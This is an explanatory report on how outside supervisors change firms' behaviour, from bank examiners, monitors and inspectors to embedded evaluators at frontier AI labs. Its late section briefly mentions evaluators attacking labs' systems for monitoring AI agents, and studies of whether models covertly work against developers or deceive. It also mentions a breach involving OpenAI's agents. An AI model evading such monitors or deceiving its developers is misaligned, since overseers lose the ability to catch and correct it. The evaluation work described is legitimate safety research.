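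In late January 2024 the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of its 737 MAX planes a month until quality improved, and it put more inspectors in the factories. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The Federal Reserve had earlier put a comparable limit on Wells Fargo's growth.

A production limit is easy to check, and it gives managers a commercial reason to fix the fault because they lose sales each month it is in force. By itself, it reduces the number of planes built without making each one safer. Any caution has to come from the conditions for lifting the limit, so the regulator must be able to tell good work from bad. Boeing's case is not a clean test, because for much of 2024 the company was making fewer than the permitted 38 planes a month anyway, after slowing its lines and then losing weeks to a strike. Any improvement that year came more from the slowdown and the inspectors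 than from the limit.

### The retreat from monitors

The Justice Department's enthusiasm for monitors has changed with each administration. It told prosecutors to use them sparingly in 2018, encouraged them again in 2021 and narrowed their use in Galeotti's memorandum of 12 May 2025. Prosecutors must now consider four things:

- whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly harms American interests
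- whether another regulator can do the job
- how good the company's compliance program and culture are by the time it settles
- whether the company has tested its controls and can keep them up to date.

The second test works only if the regulator was watching effectively, which HSBC's history makes doubtful. The memorandum partly allows for this by treating crimes committed under a regulator's supervision as a reason to appoint a monitor. It also relies on executives' sworn certificates that their program works, but Facebook's quarterly certificates show that executives may sign with little direct knowledge.

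Other changes address valid complaints. The department now caps monitors' hourly rates and approves their budgets before each phase of work. The company, the monitor and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year, which should help the monitors who used to hear nothing back from the government. The budget rule also gives prosecutors an easy way to stop an inquiry that grows beyond its plan, even if it grew because the monitor found a problem.

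The department had already started to end existing monitorships. Glencore, a Swiss commodities trader, had agreed in 2022 to pay more than $1 billion over bribery and market manipulation, and had two monitors with three-year terms. It paid them a combined $142 million in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*. In March 2025 prosecutors used their "sole discretion" under the plea agreement to end the monitoring early, according to *DOJ cuts short oversight of energy behemoth Glencore in bribery case* (Northey, 2025). Officials then reviewed other companies' monitorships and asked some monitors to stop work. Companies had been pressing for this, according to *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* (Prentice and Lynch, 2025). The department kept the monitor at TD Bank, which had pleaded guilty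 to money-laundering offences the year before.

The department's Fraud Section had almost stopped appointing monitors while official policy still favoured them. Mondaq's *Building trust from day one* counts five monitorships from the section in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024 and one in 2025. A shortage of cases doesn't explain the drop, because Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 104 corporate settlements, guilty pleas and similar outcomes across the department in 2024, more than in 2023.

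The monitorships that ended early could eventually serve as a natural experiment, because Glencore lost its monitors soon after a change of government, before their terms were up. The comparison will be imperfect because officials chose which monitorships to keep, and it will take years because foreign bribery often comes to light long after the bribes are paid.

In March 2026 the Justice Department extended to all its prosecutors a policy of generally not charging companies that confess voluntarily, cooperate and repair the damage. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes the first deal for a company that narrowly missed those terms. The company, the networking equipment maker Extreme Networks, paid about $976,000 in October over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer. If more companies confess, fewer cases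 could lead to a monitor. Public Citizen counts 205 corporate enforcement cases that the administration has dropped or reversed (Jaeger, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*, 2026).

The quality of a company's compliance program now matters more because it can decide whether the company gets a monitor. In December 2026 the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge these programs at companies that develop or use advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026).

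## What bank examiners, inspectors and auditors change

Monitors arrive after a scandal and leave within a few years, so researchers must separate the monitor's effect from the scandal's. Bank examiners supervise good and bad banks alike, and do so permanently. Governments also send safety inspectors to thousands of workplaces, and some require factories to hire pollution auditors. With so many firms under supervision, economists have found cases in which some firms got more scrutiny than others for reasons unrelated to their conduct, including two in which a lottery determined which firms got more.

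The bank studies also separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the rules. Two banks may have to hold the same amount of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to pay. Examiners may visit one every week and the other once a year. If the first bank makes safer loans, the capital requirement can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both.

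### What examiners do

Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, distinguish regulation, the rules on matters such as capital and permitted businesses, from supervision, which means watching individual banks and making them fix their weaknesses. Examiners read a bank's internal reports, question its directors, executives, auditors and risk managers, and check samples of transactions against the bank's own procedures. At the largest American banks, some examiners, called resident examiners, work in the bank's offices all year. Anthropic had this arrangement in mind when it admitted outside evaluators in 2026.

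Until the early 1990s, examiners mainly judged the loans already on a bank's books, usually once a year. They now spend much of their time on how the bank measures and limits its risks, hoping to correct bad practice before the loans go wrong. This work would be hard to replace with a rule. A rule can set a minimum capital ratio because anyone can calculate it, but examiners have to spend time inside the bank to find out whether a risk manager can really overrule a lending chief.

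When examiners find a problem, they usually send the bank a confidential notice, called a "matter requiring attention", that describes it and normally sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank writes a plan, and the examiners approve it and monitor its progress. If the bank stalls, its supervisor can issue a public order, impose fines, or restrict dividends, mergers and growth. Examiners also give each bank a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5, and a poor rating can stop a bank from buying another. Facebook's assessor had none of these powers and could only report gaps.

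### More examiner hours, safer loans

Supervisors concentrate on banks that are already in trouble, so the banks that receive more hours of examiners' time have more bad loans, lower profits and more volatile earnings. A simple comparison of banks would therefore suggest that examiners do harm. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this problem by using the Federal Reserve districts, which were drawn more than a century ago.

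The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, divides the country into twelve districts, and a regional Reserve Bank supervises the bank holding companies based in each one. The boundaries reflect where banking was important in 1913. At the end of 2014, a company with $20 billion in assets would have been the third largest in the St. Louis district, while the fifth largest in the New York district had $516 billion. If the managers of each Reserve Bank focus on the biggest companies in their own district, examiners will spend more time on a $20 billion company in St. Louis than on one of the same size in New York.

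The Federal Reserve's internal time records for 2006 to 2014 show that companies in or near the top five in their district received two to three times as many examiner hours as similar companies elsewhere, even after economists allowed for size, complexity, recent losses and confidential ratings. The economists then matched each top-ranked company with two lower-ranked companies in other districts that were similar in size, business and share of local deposits, and compared the groups from 1991 to 2014.

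The companies that received more attention had about a quarter fewer loans in serious arrears. Their profits were about 40 percent less volatile, and they were less than half as likely to have one of the worst quarters for bad loans. Earnings were an estimated 9 to 10 percent less volatile with 20 percent more examiner hours, which reduced the risk of default as much as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of assets. Only consumer loans showed no improvement, perhaps because lenders rely on credit scores for these and examiners have little to add.

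This reduction in risk did not come with a significant fall in profits or growth. The closely supervised companies grew slightly faster than their matches in one comparison and about half a percentage point a year more slowly in another, and either difference could be due to chance. But a real slowdown of half a point a year would leave a bank about 5 percent smaller after a decade, so the study rules out a large slowdown more convincingly than a small one.

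Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), which summarized the first version of their study, reported that closely supervised companies had less volatile share prices and proportionately lower returns. Shareholders could have achieved much the same thing by selling some bank shares and buying government bonds. On this evidence, supervision made banks take fewer risks without making them better at choosing profitable ones. That still benefits depositors, other banks and the public insurance fund, which bear part of the cost when a bank fails. The 2019 revision found no meaningful difference in returns, and the published version, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), kept the conclusion that profits and growth did not suffer. The effect on bad loans and earnings is therefore more secure than the claim that supervision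 cost shareholders nothing.

The economists also looked for signs of the extra supervision inside the banks, but closely supervised companies were no more likely than others to mention a risk committee or a chief risk officer in their filings to shareholders. They also received no greater number of formal notices from examiners. They may have resolved notices a little faster, though that could be due to chance. Committees and paperwork therefore would not have revealed the large difference in how the two groups' loans performed.

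The study does not establish how the examiners achieved this, but it suggests that regular contact with them may strengthen the bank's own risk managers in arguments with the people who bring in business, much as one compliance officer used a monitor's report to get proposals past reluctant managers. It also suggests that examiners may carry good practice from one bank to another.

All three economists worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, and outsiders cannot check the time records. A company that dominates its home region may also be safer for reasons the matching missed, although the results held when the economists added past growth, profits and stock market value to the comparison. More important, the largest matched company had just under $100 billion in assets, because larger ones had no comparable lower-ranked company elsewhere. The findings therefore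 provide little evidence about the banks with the most resident examiners. They also do not include the cost of the supervisors.

### The region that lost its supervisors

The 1983 move of a regional regulator's office from Little Rock to Dallas provides more direct evidence of cause and effect. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks oversaw savings and loan associations, which took deposits and traditionally made home loans. The bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, and Texas had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s. Arkansas's members of Congress resisted until their influence weakened. The official reason was better transport, and an official survey found that the savings institutions did not clearly favor or oppose the move.

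Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned rather than move to Dallas. Most of those who stayed were clerks and junior assistants. Two field supervisors were left to split responsibility for almost 500 institutions spread over 550,000 square miles. The Reagan administration's staff cuts then slowed recruitment. Examinations in the region fell by 28 percent, and the remaining ones often lasted less than a day.

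The rules did not change. Kandrac and Schlusche studied only federally chartered institutions, which faced the same capital requirements and lending limits nationwide. Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier loans for offices, shops and land development, and few of their managers had experience with such lending. The economists compared the share of assets in such investments at institutions in the five states with the share elsewhere.

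The share had moved in parallel in the two groups before the office closed. Afterwards it rose sharply in the five states and barely changed elsewhere. The extra increase averaged between 3.5 and 5 percentage points of assets over the period to June 1985. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) and others quote a figure of about 7 points, which is the gap at its widest, at the end of 1985. Institutions in the region also grew 15 to 21 percent more than the others in roughly two years.

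The institutions' reported capital ratios also improved, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The improvement came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which the accounting rules of the time let institutions count as capital. Without these items, the ratio fell by about one point. The institutions had met the reporting requirements but become more fragile, and a supervisor who read only their reports would have thought them safer.

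Early in 1986 the eleven other regional banks lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign. A supervisor who took part later testified that examinations more than tripled from 1985 and that many institutions had not had a full examination for two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The risky share of the institutions' assets stopped rising when the visiting staff arrived. The visiting staff knew nothing about these institutions beforehand, so the change probably owed more to renewed scrutiny than to any special insight.

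The results were nearly the same without Texas, where volatile oil prices and property in the 1980s could have distorted them. Savings institutions in Arkansas took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which was in a different district, though both states produced little oil. The strongest check used commercial banks of similar size in the same five states, which had the same customers and local economy but a different supervisor. Their risky lending did not change.

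Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lost supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others because they measured how strongly risky investments predicted failure in the rest of the country and applied that relationship to the five states. Failures there also cost more. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), they attribute the extra cost to longer delays in closing insolvent institutions and to more bad assets for the insurance fund.

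The supervisors had made firms more cautious, in the sense of less harm relative to activity, since the risky share of assets rose without them. They had also held back growth, which a manager in 1984 could have called a drawback of supervision. But much of that growth was not worth having, given how it was financed and what it bought.

The experiment measures what happens when supervision almost disappears, not whether adding a few examiners to a well-staffed office would help. Savings institutions also had unusually strong reasons to take risks. Many had little capital left and the government insured their deposits, so the owners would keep the gains while the public covered most of the losses. Owners with more of their own money at risk might have behaved better when supervision lapsed.

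Other studies of American banks had similar results. Hirtle and colleagues cite Rezende and Wu's finding that banks required to have more frequent examinations had smaller loan losses and higher profits. Other economists found that when supervisors close a nearby office, banks become riskier and less profitable. At some state-chartered banks, federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, research on these banks showed that they put off fixing problems until the stricter examiners arrived. The lenient examiners' visits there added paperwork and expense but led to less improvement.

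### Europe's central supervisor and the risk that moved

In 2014 the European Central Bank took over the supervision of about 130 large banks from national authorities. These banks had more than €30 billion in assets or were very large relative to their country's economy. Smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors, but the same rules applied to both groups. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used German loan records to study the effects of the change.

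One study covered 43 banks that used their own statistical models to decide how risky each loan was, 29 of which moved to the central supervisor. The models affect how much capital a bank needs. If a bank lends €100 million, its model gives the loan a "risk weight" of 50 percent, and its capital requirement is 10.5 percent, it must fund €5.25 million of the loan with capital. A weight of 57 percent would raise that to almost €6 million. Banks therefore gain from models that understate risk, and supervisors check the models to prevent that.

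Many German companies borrow from several banks at once, so economists could compare the risk estimates that a large bank and a small bank gave the same borrower at the same time. Before the change, the large banks' risk weights were about 8 points lower than the small banks', even though the large banks lost more on these loans. After the change, the large banks' weights rose by about 7 points relative to the small banks', which closed almost all of the gap. Actual losses on the loans did not change, so the large banks were reporting existing risk more honestly rather than making riskier loans.

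National supervisors had evidently been easier on their biggest banks. The researchers found no similar leniency towards banks making heavy losses, which suggests that supervisors were lenient because of the banks' size rather than out of concern for banks in trouble. The makeup of the supervisory teams supports this. A German bank with a subsidiary elsewhere in the euro area had more foreign supervisors on its team, and banks with more foreign supervisors reported higher risk weights than other banks of similar size and complexity.

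More distant supervision also had a drawback. A good model gives a safe company a very low probability of default and a shaky one a high probability, while a poor model gives both something in the middle. Under the central supervisor, the large banks' estimates had about 6 percent less spread than those of banks that stayed with German supervisors. For their safer loans, the models became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The small banks' models improved. The central supervisor was fairer but knew less. Monitors face the same trade-off, since an outsider who knows the company well may be too close to it.

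Stricter treatment also changed who held the risk. The large banks cut their lending to a given company by about 10 percent more than the small banks did, and cut most for risky borrowers. The small banks then held a larger share of the risky loans. The shift was stronger in corporate bonds, which are easy to sell, and the small banks ended up with almost all of the risky ones. Companies that had depended on the large banks got less funding and had lower sales, investment and employment.

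A study of only the large banks would have overstated how much supervision reduced risky lending. Suppose those banks shed €100 million of risky loans and small banks picked up €80 million of them. Total risky lending would then have fallen by only €20 million. The €80 million might be less dangerous at small banks, which are easier to close in an orderly way, or more dangerous, because small banks have less sophisticated risk management. Haselmann and colleagues leave that question open.

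In the United States, Hirtle and colleagues found no significant fall in lending at closely supervised companies, but they did not trace what happened to the risky borrowers those companies turned away. Hirtle and Kovner report that the wider evidence is mixed on whether supervision reduces lending, either at the supervised banks or across the banking system.

### A penalty that ends when the repairs are done

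Supervisors rarely use their strongest tools in public. The best-known exception is the limit on Wells Fargo's growth. According to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*, authorities fined the bank $185 million in 2016 after finding that it had opened roughly 1.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2011 and 2015. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* announced that the bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk controls. It could still take deposits and make loans. It also agreed to replace four directors within the year.

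That size was $1.95 trillion in assets. Schroeder and LaCapra (2018) reported in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* that the bank expected the limit to cost it $300 million to $400 million in profit that year. This was small for a bank that had earned about $22 billion the year before, but the effect of a fixed limit grows over time. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 4 percent a year, the limit would have held back about $80 billion of assets after one year and more than $600 billion after seven. Unlike a fine, which is the same however long the company takes to repair the fault, a growth limit costs the company more with each further year of delay than it did the year before.

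The order also set conditions for lifting the growth limit. Under the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent*, the bank had to adopt and carry out acceptable plans for its board's oversight and its risk management, and an independent third party had to review the improvements. The Federal Reserve then made its own assessment and lifted the limit in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. It ended the rest of the order only in March 2026, after a second outside review and proof that the improvements worked, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). HSBC's agreement with prosecutors, by contrast, expired on its scheduled date.

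Wells Fargo (2025) said it had rebuilt its management team, simplified its business and become "a different and far stronger company". Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's former head of supervision, credited management, the board and "strict supervision", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Both had an interest in calling the repair a success. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists further cases against the bank after 2018, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission over its treatment of investment clients. Some of these cases may concern older conduct, so they don't show that the repairs failed, but they make it harder to date any improvement.

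The case has no comparison bank and no public count of harm before and after, so the evidence that the limit made Wells Fargo more careful is much weaker than the evidence about examiners' hours. The limit restricted harmless loans as well as harmful products, and in April 2020 the Federal Reserve had to make an exception so that the bank could lend more to small businesses during the pandemic. While the limit lasted, it also hurt customers who would have benefited from a bigger Wells Fargo. As with Boeing's production limit, any gain in safety had to come from the conditions for lifting it.

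How long an open-ended penalty lasts also depends on the supervisor's willingness to end it. Officials have a reason to delay, because they take the blame if a scandal follows but rarely hear about the loans that the limit prevented. Two older Federal Reserve orders against Wells Fargo, issued in 2011 over mortgages, stayed in force until February 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

### Surprise safety inspections in California

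California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compares 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 matched workplaces that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one.

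Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent compared with the others. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent, which suggests that inspections prevented some serious injuries, although a few very expensive accidents can skew this figure. The researchers estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000 over the year of the visit and the next four. They detected no loss of jobs or sales, and the inspected firms were no more likely to close, but with about 400 pairs, they could have missed a small loss.

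The source of the injury figures matters as much as the lottery. Employers keep their own injury logs, and inspectors check them, so a workplace may record more injuries after an inspection only because it has learned to fill in the log. Levine and colleagues instead used workers' compensation claims, which injured workers have a reason to file whether or not an inspector has visited, and which insurers have a reason to check. Better record-keeping could have hidden the improvement if they had used the logs.

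The effect of corporate monitors faded after they left, but an inspection that lasts a day or two seems to reduce injuries for several years. This may be because inspections lead to physical changes, such as a guard on a machine, that stay in place without further attention. That is a guess, since the study did not record which changes each employer made.

### Paying auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth could lose the client to one who did not. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a remedy and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

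Their two-year trial covered 473 factories, and a lottery assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a friendly one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back to the factory and repeated a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

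Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, where a factory would pass with the most plausible number. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not.

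The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The heaviest polluters made most of the reduction. The pollution limits and fines had not changed, but the factories apparently expected the regulator to act on bad readings once it received them, at least for the worst offenders. Where the regulator ignores reports, honest audits would probably change much less.

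Because the trial made all the changes at once, it cannot show which mattered most. Random assignment and central payment removed auditors' reason to please the factory, while repeat readings gave them reason to fear being caught. A regulator that copied only one of these changes might not get the same result. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The trial is the closest thing to a direct test of the arrangement in Facebook's privacy orders, where the company picks and pays its own assessor. But smoke is easier to measure than the quality of a privacy program, and a second engineer can repeat a smoke reading. The certificate PwC gave Facebook had no equivalent check.

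### Harms that someone counts

Researchers could measure supervision in these settings because of how scrutiny was distributed and who kept the records.

| Study | Why some firms got more scrutiny | What the researchers counted | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirtle and colleagues | District boundaries from 1913 | Loans in arrears, swings in profit and share prices | Banks, and the stock market |
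| Kandrac and Schlusche | An office move | Risky real estate, growth, failures | Savings institutions, and the insurance fund |
| Haselmann and colleagues | A size threshold | Risk estimates for the same borrower, loan losses | Banks, in a national loan register |
| Levine and colleagues | A lottery | Injury claims | Workers and insurers |
| Duflo and colleagues | A lottery | Pollution readings | Independent engineers |

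In every case the harm, or a good sign of it, occurs often and can be counted. A bank has thousands of loans, some of which go bad every quarter, and a dangerous factory has injuries every year. Few of the harms in the earlier cases were both frequent and countable. Nobody could count the rival browsers that Microsoft's decree saved, for example.

Hirtle and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since supervision exists to prevent bank failures and failures were too rare among their banks to study. They used arrears and volatile earnings instead, but such substitutes are only as good as their link to failure. Kandrac and Schlusche could check their substitute, risky real estate lending, because hundreds of savings institutions eventually failed. Those with more of these loans failed more often. Regulators had also identified the loans as risky beforehand, so the researchers did not choose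 the measure afterwards to fit the result. Until 1980 regulators required 7 or 8 percent capital against these loans, compared with 3 percent for ordinary home loans.

Researchers also need figures that someone other than the supervised firm can check. Savings institutions reported healthier capital while their real position got worse, and Gujarat's auditors wrote down whatever reading would pass. Researchers who had accepted those figures would have concluded that weak supervision made institutions safer and that Gujarat's factories already obeyed the law.

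Even with good data, the benefit of close supervision may not appear for years. In ordinary times, the closely supervised American banks differed little from the banks they were matched with. The difference emerged when loans went bad widely, in the early 1990s, around 2001 and in the 2008 financial crisis. A study of the same banks that covered only the calm years in between would have found hardly any effect from the examiners' hours.

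## Who oversees frontier AI labs now

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared its new outside evaluators to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, Anthropic invited its evaluators and can withdraw the invitation. Most of the outsiders now monitoring frontier AI labs from the inside are there because the lab agreed to have them. State laws add publishing and reporting duties, and European officials can demand that a company withdraw a model.

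How much these arrangements can change what a lab does depends on what the overseers can see, what they can publish, whether they can stop anything, and what happens if the lab refuses to cooperate.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". A month later the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the evidence, because some would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Outsiders could instead read the evidence and publish their conclusions.

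Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and desks, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information that falls into predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

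METR used some of these rights in November. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

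Readers therefore have to take much of METR's estimate on trust, but they did learn something that Anthropic had not told them. The company's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

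METR also disagreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR could publish that view but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

Labs don't redact everything so heavily. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models and those models' written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from what it notes, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. The pace of research is more sensitive because competitors would like to know it, and it is also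 one of the subjects on which the public most depends on outsiders.

Evaluators can find concrete faults too. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in the year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Specific vulnerabilities are more useful than general opinions about risk because the company can fix them and the evaluators can retry the attacks.

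The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the labs, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges is right about authority, but the point about independence is weaker than it looked in September, because METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public and disclosed the redactions. METR also took no payment for its study of research speed, only free use of Anthropic's models, and it reported commitments of about $71 million from its own fundraising in August.

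Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is more vulnerable to that criticism. Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could help.

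Independent evaluators would still need good tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the evaluators' ties and the state of the science. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in October that evaluators use such different methods that their results are hard to compare.

### OpenAI's four assessors

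Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It has six people there for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
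- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The terms support that argument. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It can see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can request redactions. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI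 refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction on Transluce, because several recent failures happened before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have prevented the summer breach of Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Under the Transluce agreement, evaluators could find a similar problem in an internal model, but they would have to leave it out of their public report.

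Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against an employee's mistake, but it also gives the company some control over testimony that might embarrass it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

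EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and adds that the restrictions might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. So far, the main drawback for OpenAI of refusing access is publicity. None of the four groups can stop a training run or a release, and OpenAI would break no law by ending the pilots.

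### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's 2025 commitments to Delaware and California are the closest thing to a consent decree for an AI lab. The company began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed both states' acceptance to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed the terms in a *Statement of No Objection*, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with similar terms.

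OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

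On paper, this is a stronger power than those of Facebook's privacy committee and assessor or Microsoft's technical committee, none of which could hold back a product. But the committee is part of the organisation it oversees. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director. When the terms took effect, the other three members sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board.

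No judge entered these terms as an order, so OpenAI could not be held in contempt of court for breaking them. An attorney general would have to sue to enforce them. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of major governance changes, which should at least prevent OpenAI from quietly rewriting the arrangement.

The commitments have already affected outside evaluation. Under the November agreement, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, and the committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including those about internal models. The committee, unlike the evaluators, can stop a release, but it depends on others for much of its information. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether this power has changed anything. The terms do not require the committee to announce when it delays a model, so it could appear inactive even if it is effective.

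Courts also supervise two other frontier developers, but for different reasons. Meta's privacy terms cover how it handles users' data, and Google's judgment covers competition in search. Neither order assigns anyone to decide whether a new model is dangerous.

### The laws in force

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold there. The table compares the three laws with the clearest duties and penalties. The dates and New York's terms come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

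| Law | What officials can see | What the public can see | Power over a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Serious incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety frameworks; a report on each new model | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks | None | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
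| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Documents on request; the model itself, including its source code | A summary of the training data | Officials can demand that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

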